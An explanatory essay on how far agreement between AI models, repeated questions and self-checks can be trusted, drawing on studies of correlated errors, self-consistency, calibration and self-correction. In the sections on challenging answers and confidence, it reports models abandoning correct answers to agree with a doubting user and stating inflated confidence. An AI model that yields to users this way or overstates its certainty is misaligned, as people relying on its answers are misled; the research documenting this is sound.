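Confidence in guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and it starts to fall after the third. Witnesses are so unreliable that ten of them would almost never all pick out a guilty man in a fair identity parade, but they would do so about a third of the time in a biased one. Each further identification raises the odds of a biased parade, relative to a fair one with a guilty man, by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.7. After ten identifications, the combined factor is about 240, which is enough to outweigh the low initial probability of bias. If the parade was biased, the identifications are no evidence of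 guilt, so confidence falls back towards 50%.

Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. According to the Talmud, if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, found a defendant guilty, the defendant went free. Capital cases usually had 23 judges, and a unanimous guilty verdict suggested that something had gone wrong with the trial.

The two assistants from the earlier example can behave like those witnesses. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the assistants' error correlation of 0.39 comes entirely from questions that every source gets wrong. Then every source is wrong on 8.9% of questions, and on the rest each is independently wrong 12.2% of the time. Confidence in a unanimous answer is 87% with two sources, 84% with five, 74% with ten and 43% with twenty. If nine of ten sources agreed and one dissented, the majority would almost certainly be right, because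 the dissent would rule out a shared failure.

That last result depends on an unrealistically neat model. A source can escape a common mistake by luck, so one dissenting answer proves less in practice. The fall in confidence also depends on the sources being fairly unreliable on ordinary questions. If each of ten sources were right 99% of the time outside the shared failures, all ten would be right on about 90% of those questions, so their agreement would not be surprising. For a user with two or three good assistants, the ceiling on confidence matters more than the fall. But when many sources give the same answer to a question that some would be expected to get wrong, looking for a common cause is worthwhile before counting each source as separate evidence.

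### Does a follower's opinion count?

Copying is the simplest reason for two sources to agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, so judged by track record, each is worth consulting. But a follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so the second bracket in the formula for two sources is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence.

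This holds even if the follower doesn't accept everything the guru says. If he accepts 40% of the guru's opinions, and is no more likely to accept a true one than a false one, the bracket is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, a second believer must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. He might have formed his belief separately, as a second eyewitness does, or he might have examined the first person's reasons and looked for objections.

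Goldman concludes that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should treat experts as independent until they have reason not to. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often learn from the same third parties, so independence is a poor default. His answer applies even more strongly to AI models because they share so much training text.

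In 2006 David Coady agreed that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denied the general rule that dependent opinions are worthless. He argued that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady did find some truth in Goldman's principle, which he explained using what economists call an information cascade. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. Once the first few have made the same choice, it can be reasonable for the next person to follow them even if her own evidence points the other way. From then on, an observer learns very little from each new choice.

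Jennifer Lackey raises a different objection, which *Belief Dependence*, by Zach Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about the knights and knaves), describes and answers. Suppose a student cheating in a logic exam sees that Anna has one answer while Beth and Chad have the other, and that Chad copied from Beth. Lackey thinks it matters how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence for her answer. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. If he copied blindly, he wasn't reasoning as well as Anna and Beth, which is enough to discount his answer without any special rule about dependence.

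Barnett replies with a case in which everyone reasons well. There are two ways to tell a chick's sex, by its head movements or by its walk, and each is right 90% of the time. Dawn uses the first method and judges a bird female, while millions of people use the second and judge it male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions count for no more than one person, and an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Even though the millions haven't copied each other and may never have met, their agreement adds nothing because anyone could have predicted it.

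Barnett's test of complete dependence is whether one could have been certain in advance that the second person would agree with the first. The test handles Lackey's cases well. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks her answers, always agreeing when she is right and catching half of her mistakes. His agreement is twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raises the odds on her answer from 5 to 1 to 10 to 1, or from 83% to 91%. If we know that Chad never changes an answer after checking it, his agreement adds no evidence. If we already know that he judged Beth reliable and decided to copy her, his judgement of her is evidence, but the copied answer adds nothing more.

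Goldman's ratio is the more general test, as another of Barnett's examples shows. Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six. Otherwise, he copies her answer. Nobody could be certain that he would agree with Beth, but his answer adds no information for someone who has seen hers. Barnett explains this as a mixture of dependence and random noise. The ratio accounts for the case directly, since Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

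The dispute is therefore mostly about how real followers behave. Goldman is right about anyone who would agree equally often whether the source was right or wrong, but as Lackey points out, many people who rely on others don't do that. An AI model that has to check another model's answer is in the same position as Chad checking Beth's.

The majority of a large group can also remain reliable when its members copy a little. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who each follow an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise judge independently. The leader and the independent voters are each right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a share of about (1 − f) × p of the others will still be right. If f is below 1 − 1 ÷ (2p), that share is above one half, and the majority of a large group can overrule the leader. If p is 80%, the limit on f is 37.5%. If the voters copy more than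 that, the majority of a very large group is right only when the leader is, which is 80% of the time.

Dependence between sources can even make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett describes two people who are each right five times in six but never wrong on the same question. If they agree, they must be right, whereas agreement between two independent people with the same record would be right 25 times in 26, or 96% of the time. He accepts that such a perfect pair is unrealistic, but people with complementary skills may come close. A second source with different weaknesses can therefore raise confidence more than a more accurate one with the same weaknesses. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time answers a yes-or-no question. Agreement from an independent source with the same accuracy raises confidence to 94%. Agreement from a source that is right 90% of the time raises it only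 to 89% if the first source also makes all of the second's mistakes.

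## What does asking the same model again buy?

When a user asks the same assistant a question twice, both answers reflect the same training, so their errors are far from independent. The answers can still differ, though, and the user can learn something from whether they do.

People rarely repeat a question word for word. More often they challenge the answer in the same chat or ask the assistant to rate it, and both create problems that plain repetition doesn't.

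### Repeating the question

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. Even someone who doesn't know his birthday can tell that at least two are wrong and that the model was guessing.

Asking the same model again can't expose an error to which it assigns nearly all its probability. For example, a model that learned Minnesota's old rule about ballot witnesses may repeat that rule on almost every run. A user who sees this steady error five times has no more reason to believe it than a user who sees it once.

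The value of a repeated answer therefore depends on how many of the model's errors are steady. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of questions of some kind and repeats a right answer 95% of the time in a fresh chat. Half of its errors are steady and also come back 95% of the time, while the other half are guesses that come back 10% of the time. Overall, a wrong answer comes back 52.5% of the time. Repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.8, and raises confidence in the answer from 90% to 94%. A different answer on the second run lowers confidence in the first answer to 49%. If every error were steady, a repeated answer would leave confidence at 90%.

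In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common final answer. They wanted better answers, but others soon began to use the agreement between answers as a measure of confidence. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, generates more answers to the same prompt and looks for claims in the first answer that the others don't support.

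Semantic entropy, from work by Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, allows for differences in wording. It sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, it then computes

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 1, and ten different meanings give 3.3. A high value suggests guessing.

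Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well methods that ask the same model again detect consistent errors. They called an error consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. Across nine open models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking again may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

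Tan and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in four of the smaller models. Given one of each at random, it identified the wrong answer 82% to 92% of the time when the error was scattered, but only 36% to 54% of the time when the error was steady. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing because steady errors, by definition, never vary, while right answers sometimes do.

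*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of whether agreement is a sign of correctness. In a graduate computing course, 53 students put questions to three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family, repeating each question 50 times, and collected 265,000 answers. Some questions came from a mathematics competition and the rest from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions with four options each. On 77% of the science results, GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

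GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the science questions overall and on 52% of those where it agreed with itself this strongly, which gives strong agreement a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. These figures imply that it was right on roughly a third of the questions where its answers varied more, so variation was a stronger sign of a wrong answer than agreement was of a right one. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to work step by step, with accuracy of 58% overall and 72% on questions with strong agreement.

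Many of these errors depended little on the particular run or prompt. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every student who tried it, although each had written a separate prompt.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. The questions were also very hard, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are wrong. These results are therefore not a reason to expect half of an assistant's consistent answers to everyday questions to be false.

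Ding ran a small check on newer models, asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same 48 science questions ten times each. Opus, the most advanced of the three, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rates were 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Haiku. Forty-eight questions are too few to rank the models, but all three still gave some wrong answers consistently.

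### "Are you sure?"

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested how models respond when a user doubts their answers. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" In a separate trial, starting from the same first answers, they replied "You are wrong!" whether or not the answer was correct.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled | Right after "You are wrong!" |
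|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 | 2 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 | 72 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 | 9 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 | 6 | 77 |

The two middle columns count how often each model switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, after being asked "Are you sure?" Gemini 3 Pro made nine such switches, seven of them to the right answer. GPT-5.2 made 78, of which 72 were from right to wrong. A user who always accepted the second answer would have gained slightly with Gemini and lost half of the right answers with GPT-5.2.

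An answer that a model keeps when challenged is only slightly more likely to be right. Gemini kept 167 right answers, and 24 of its wrong answers stayed wrong. If those 24 were all unchanged, 87% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 84.5% of its answers before the challenge.

Saadat and Nemzer attribute much of the switching to training on human ratings. They cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in which raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings becomes more likely to apologize and change its answer when a user expresses doubt.

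A change of answer is weak evidence of error if the assistant tends to give way when doubted. Suppose an assistant, on reconsidering, would change 40% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. A change would then be 20 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. If 80% of first answers are right, a changed answer would have an 83% chance of having been wrong at first. Now suppose the assistant gives way to any sign of doubt half the time and reconsiders the other half. It would change 70% of wrong answers and 51% of right ones, so a change would be only 1.4 times as likely after a wrong answer, and the chance that the first answer was wrong would be only 26%. Like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, a fully deferential assistant would respond the same way whether the answer was right or wrong.

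Saadat and Nemzer never repeated the question in neutral words, so some of the changes may be random variation that any second run would show. The models are also no longer new, and their results differ too much to be a good guide to any other model. GPT-5.2, oddly, lost far more right answers after mild doubt than after flat contradiction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse.

Users often give a reason for their doubt, such as something they have read. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option that the same model had earlier been told to write. They gave no hint that a person disagreed. The models still abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

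On average, one sentence of argument worked about as well as ten. The subject mattered much more, with models overall abandoning correct answers 21% of the time in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and leaving them on might have made the models steadier. They also didn't test whether a good argument would correct a wrong answer, so the flip rates don't show how well the models tell good arguments from bad. But a user who types "I read that it's five days, isn't it?" can't take agreement as confirmation, because she supplied the answer.

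### Asking for a verdict or a percentage

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own proposed answers and asked whether each was correct. They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes", and in large models, answers with a higher probability were more often correct. But a user of an ordinary assistant sees only the word, and a model will usually print "yes" whether it gives that reply a probability of 60% or 99%.

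Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works on tasks where reliable outside feedback is available, such as the results of running code. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed a more structured approach, in which the model turns its draft into short factual questions, answers them, and revises anything in the draft that doesn't match the answers.

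Results since then have been mixed. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without reasoning modes reviewed their answers to materials science questions. The reviews made 342 answers worse and improved 233. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to something correct. By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that asking models to refine their answers raised average scores on several tests, for instance from 86% to 92% on school mathematics.

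The biggest gain in that second study, from 19% to 41% on hard science questions, may overstate how well a second attempt catches factual mistakes. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the starting score of 19% suggests that something besides ignorance lowered it, such as answers in the wrong format or too little step-by-step reasoning. A second attempt can fix those problems without detecting any factual mistake.

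Models seem worse at spotting errors in text that appears as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that models could correct in someone else's text but missed in their own. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it and 17.3% of the time when the reasoning was its own. In a chat, the first answer appears as the assistant's own turn, where the model is worse at finding errors.

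A reasoning model has usually checked its answer before the user sees it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did on mathematics problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of the further checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the models' reasoning text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. A user who then asks the model to double-check is therefore unlikely to do much better, at least on problems of this kind.

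A user can ask a model how confident it is as a percentage, but the figure can be misleading. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard tests, where a user most needs a warning, and underconfident on some easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34%, while the real chance was about 10%.

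Across the whole age-at-death test, the reasoning models' average confidence was within a percentage point of their score, while the other models' was about 14 points too high. In another test, which more closely resembles a second query, Michael and colleagues showed the models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident on that test too.

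Some current models hardly vary their confidence scores. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models questions about a folder of financial documents and requested a confidence score with each answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers scores of 90% or above, averaging 98.5%, and got 83% of them right. A user couldn't have used those scores to find the 17% that were wrong. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers scores in the same range, averaging 94.5%, and got 95% of them right.

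The size of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is uncertain because there were only 41 different questions and the grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong. Sánchez still found many confident errors under every scoring method.

Published calibration scores can also mislead. Saadat and Nemzer asked their four models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added that number to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, and they describe its confidence as well aligned. But a model with the same accuracy would have scored 13,800 by rating its confidence at 100 every time, so the score is no evidence that Gemini was more confident when it was right. GPT-5.2's 8,543 points are more impressive, because constant ratings of 100 would have given it only 6,600, so it must have been less confident,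 on average, in its wrong answers. But it also gave up 72 right answers when a user asked whether it was sure.

A model's stated confidence is more useful when combined with agreement between repeated answers. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They measured how often each signal ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one. A single stated confidence did so 69% to 74% of the time, depending on the field, and agreement between two runs did so 63% to 71% of the time. Averaging the two signals over two runs raised this to 75% to 84%, better than either signal alone over eight runs. Having the model reread and rate its reasoning in a separate pass worked about as well as asking for a percentage along with the answer.

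### A better way to ask again

For a short factual answer, the most informative second query is probably the original question, asked in a new chat, in neutral words and without the first answer. A new chat removes the assistant's earlier text. Neutral wording avoids suggesting an answer that a deferential model might agree with, and leaving out the first answer makes the model produce one again, which the user can compare with the first. The Minnesota voter would do better to ask "Who can witness an absentee ballot in Minnesota?" than "Is it true that only registered voters and notaries can?" She can also ask for a percentage each time, as Del and colleagues did, though they tested mid-sized open models on exam-style questions.

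No single experiment has compared this procedure with all the others. The case for it comes from separate findings about deference, blind spots and repeated runs, and the direct evidence for new chats is modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a new session, given only the text, was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not clearly better than a single review in the old session. The new-session review and the single old-session review each caught a little over a quarter of the planted errors. Song had to discard one set of results because the records were unreliable.

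Changing the wording may catch errors that exact repetition misses. Ding shuffled the order of the options in 48 of the science questions and ran each version 50 times. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 56% of these questions. Some of its apparent certainty had come from an option's position on the list, which repeating the identical prompt would not have revealed. The phrasing of an open question can favour one answer in a similar way.

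It also helps to ask for details that a model would be unlikely to guess the same way twice. Schwartz could have opened several new chats and asked each for the judges, the date and the docket number in *Varghese*. Since the case was invented, those details would probably have differed from one chat to the next. He actually asked whether the case was real, which allowed only two answers, and an assistant could easily give the same wrong one every time.

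The Minnesota voter would get less from this. Her assistant's mistake is probably consistent, so a new chat with the same model is likely to repeat it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that a model from another family is often a better checker than the model that wrote the answer, but it may not help her if it learned the old rule too. If the second answer matches the first, she has ruled out a wild guess, but she should still look up the current law before she chooses a witness.

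## What does asking a different model buy?

A model from another developer has had different training, so it may catch mistakes that the first model would repeat in every new chat. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that, on reasoning tests, error correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models from the same developer, and 0.47 between models from different developers. Most of the improvement came from switching models, and switching developers added little. Even between developers, the errors were far from independent.

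### Why rival models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, so the models tend to learn the same outdated rules and lack the same obscure facts. When two models lack a fact, they often make up the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that relied on software components that don't exist. More than one model had come up with the same name in 55% of cases for modules, one kind of component, and in 25% of cases for the other kinds. The paper's likely explanation is that the training data has gaps and different models get confused in similar ways.

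Similar training methods may also push models towards the same guess. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models from more than twenty developers on questions with many equally good answers, asking for just one. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers in one category, and mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. People's answers were more varied in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison. In open models with published versions from successive stages of training, the largest shift towards these common answers came from fine-tuning on example responses after the initial training. None of these answers is wrong, but a model that has to guess at a fact may well give the same answer as other models.

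Some questions also have a wrong answer that every model is prone to give. Liu examined the science questions on which four models had agreed on a wrong answer and found that all four had followed the same habit, such as reporting a chemical quantity in the textbook's default unit. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten yes-or-no features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of at most 3,000 questions, so comparing their answers would not have revealed those errors.

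*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation for predictions. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events that had since been settled, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro suggests that the causes are overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture.

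The 0.77 is misleading, though. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasters therefore tend to have positive errors when an event doesn't happen and negative ones when it does. Two people who picked probabilities at random, on questions where half the events happened, would have an error correlation of 0.75 on this measure. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

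### How often models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question had four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong picks. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong picks.

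On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a model and the average) added about 5 points to the match rate.

Good models aren't necessarily wrong together more often, because they make fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes are probably concentrated on trick questions, very hard questions and questions with a mistake in the answer key, where we would expect good models to give the same answer. But when two leading assistants are both wrong, they are less likely to disagree and so alert the user.

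Kohli had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. If the models' errors had been independent apart from some pairs being harder than others, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. By the formula given earlier, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

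The nine models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were still much more reliable than those of the individual models, which scored only 64% to 72%. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous enough to divide the human readers, so some of the "errors" are readings that a minority of people shared.

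Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for questions that every model gets wrong, because no vote among the models can get those right. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and errors in the answer key or the grading may account for some of them. Chen's best estimate from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, so knowing how often two models fail together isn't enough to predict how often a large group will.

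Models were more likely to all get a question wrong when it didn't come with answer options. When 52 models answered 130 graduate science questions with four options each, at least one model got each question right. In a group that large, some model is likely to pick the right option by luck. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions that no group had jointly failed, and every model was wrong on 10 of them, or 12.7%, with a plausible range of 6% to 22%. People rarely give an assistant a list of options, so this figure is closer to ordinary use. Wrong answers to an open question can differ, though, and the disagreement would at least warn the user.

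*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which together averaged 75%, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust.

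At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The result is therefore poor evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer.

There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One depended on a government resolution that the models hadn't been shown, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. The correct options for the other two were "both" and "none", and models tend to choose more concrete options instead. Shared failures in tests are therefore partly the fault of the questions, and a user's question can have similar faults. If she leaves out a document or date that the answer depends on, every assistant she asks will lack it.

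Asking each model the question again may not expose a shared error either. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions, and on six of them, all four were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, in most cases both gave it consistently when asked again. The sample is too small to show that they shared more wrong answers than they would by chance.

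### Where a different model helps

Other experiments found clear gains. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports on open models that checked one another's answers on nine tests, ranging from Sudoku to social science. Its main measure was how much more often approved answers were right than answers in general, which is also how much an approval should raise a user's confidence. This gain was largest when the approving model came from another family and smallest when a model approved its own answer.

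The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, probably because they had already checked them while working, but they were among the best at checking answers from other model families.

The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes far less work than solving the puzzle, and a checker can follow a calculation line by line. But checking a date takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so a model that has learned the wrong date will tend to approve it. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

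Liu had four models from different developers independently solve each problem once. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer among the four was right on 21, while the most common of 32 answers from a single model was right on 13. The other models in the group may have been better at mathematics, but when Liu matched groups for size and accuracy, different models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12 to 17 percentage points on that competition. Liu also used the four models' answers to choose among 12 attempts by one model. This beat choosing that model's own majority answer by 20 points on the competition problems, but by only 2.6 to 6.6 points on graduate science questions.

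In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much the checker's strength matters. Small models answered each mathematics problem four times. When the answers differed, a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, read the competing solutions and chose one without knowing how many votes each had. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 94.1% on school mathematics, from 56.4% to 66.0% on competition problems, and from 24.0% to 36.7% on a harder set. With a stricter checking procedure, the large model gained 3.5 to 5.9 points over the vote, while the small models lost 2.2 to 3.3 points when they applied the same procedure to their own answers.

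Under the stricter procedure, the large model was 12 to 49 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. When the small models checked their own work, this likelihood ratio was below 2. A majority vote is also evidence, so a checker's approval has to be stronger evidence to justify overruling it. On school mathematics, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time and an answer with one vote was right 10% of the time, so overruling a three-to-one majority required a likelihood ratio above 32.

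Agrawal and colleagues can't say whether the checker succeeded because it was larger, because it had been trained to reason, or because it came from another model family. They also didn't test how well it solved the original problems itself. If it would have scored higher that way, a user would have done better to ask it in the first place.

### Why the results differ

A second model can fail as a check because it makes many mistakes or because it makes the same ones as the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates these two causes using the formula for two sources given earlier. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 4.2% of false claims. If the second is replaced by an equally accurate model from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, that share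 drops to 3.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 5% of false claims, the share drops to 2.9%.

Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured on 15 open models, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's internal state. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether a second model comes from a different family is a weak guide to how useful it will be.

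The task also made a large difference. Gorbett and colleagues looked at the models' own yes-or-no answers too, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. Of the claims that a typical pair of models accepted, under 3% were false on a set of simple facts, but 8% to 37% were false on three sets that required judging a text. The models had reasoning switched off and would probably have done better with it on.

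If the first answer includes mathematical working or computer code, a second model can examine it and may find the faulty step. A bare fact gives it nothing to examine, so the second model should instead answer the original question without seeing the first answer, just as the same model should when asked again.

A judge is also limited by the accuracy of its own answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, it overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A weak assistant is therefore a poor check on a strong one, since many of its objections will be its own errors.

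In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models share errors than checking which company made them. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. On all ten unrelated tests, pairs with fewer shared patterns were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers. When groups of five models chosen this way answered by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest and few users could run this analysis, but it shows that some combinations of models are better than others.

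### What agreement and disagreement tell the user

Liu's and Kohli's results show how far a unanimous answer can be trusted on different material. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Material | Models | Majority answer right, all questions | Right when unanimous | Right when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Liu) | 4 | 96% | 99.5% | about 73% |
| Graduate science (Liu) | 4 | 37% | 77% | 31% |
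| Broad knowledge (Liu) | 4 | 46% | 70% | 23% |
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 72% | 91% | 63% |

Unanimity was evidence of a right answer in all four cases, with a likelihood ratio of about 9 in mathematics, 6 in science, 4 for the sentences and 3 for broad knowledge. A unanimous answer to a mathematics problem was almost certainly right, but three in ten unanimous answers to the broad-knowledge questions were wrong.

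The science figure is based on only 26 unanimous answers. Liu's models also did oddly badly on those questions compared with Chen's, which averaged 66% on multiple-choice questions from the same set. Better-performing models might be right more often when they agree.

When models disagree, at least one answer is wrong or the models have understood the question differently. The disagreement doesn't show which answer to believe, and the majority can be wrong. For example, a user who took the most common answer to the earlier question about Arizona's signature deadline could easily have got the old date. If one assistant disagrees with the rest and mentions a recent change in the law, the user should look up that change before deciding which answer to believe.

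Models that agree on a falsehood sometimes contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reader can see this without knowing the right answer. Depending on the material, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. The Minnesota voter could try it by asking in one chat whether a witness must be a registered voter or a notary, and in another whether an unregistered adult citizen may be a witness. But a model that has thoroughly learned the old rule will get both wrong without contradicting itself, so consistent answers don't prove that the model is right.

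### When one better model is the better buy

A second assistant of the same quality doesn't by itself give the user more right answers, because she has no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree. In the earlier example with correlated errors, two assistants that were each right 80% of the time agreed on 76% of questions. A user who found the correct answer elsewhere for the other 24% would be right on 94% of questions. A user who just picked one of the two answers would still be right only 80% of the time, and would do better with a single assistant that is right 90% of the time.

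Adding weaker models to a vote can reduce accuracy. Chen took every possible group of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Kohli's panel of nine also trailed its best member, by 6.5 points on a second set of sentences and 2.5 on a third. The researchers identified the best model after seeing the scores, which a user can't do, but published tests on similar questions can give her a reasonable idea of which assistant to prefer.

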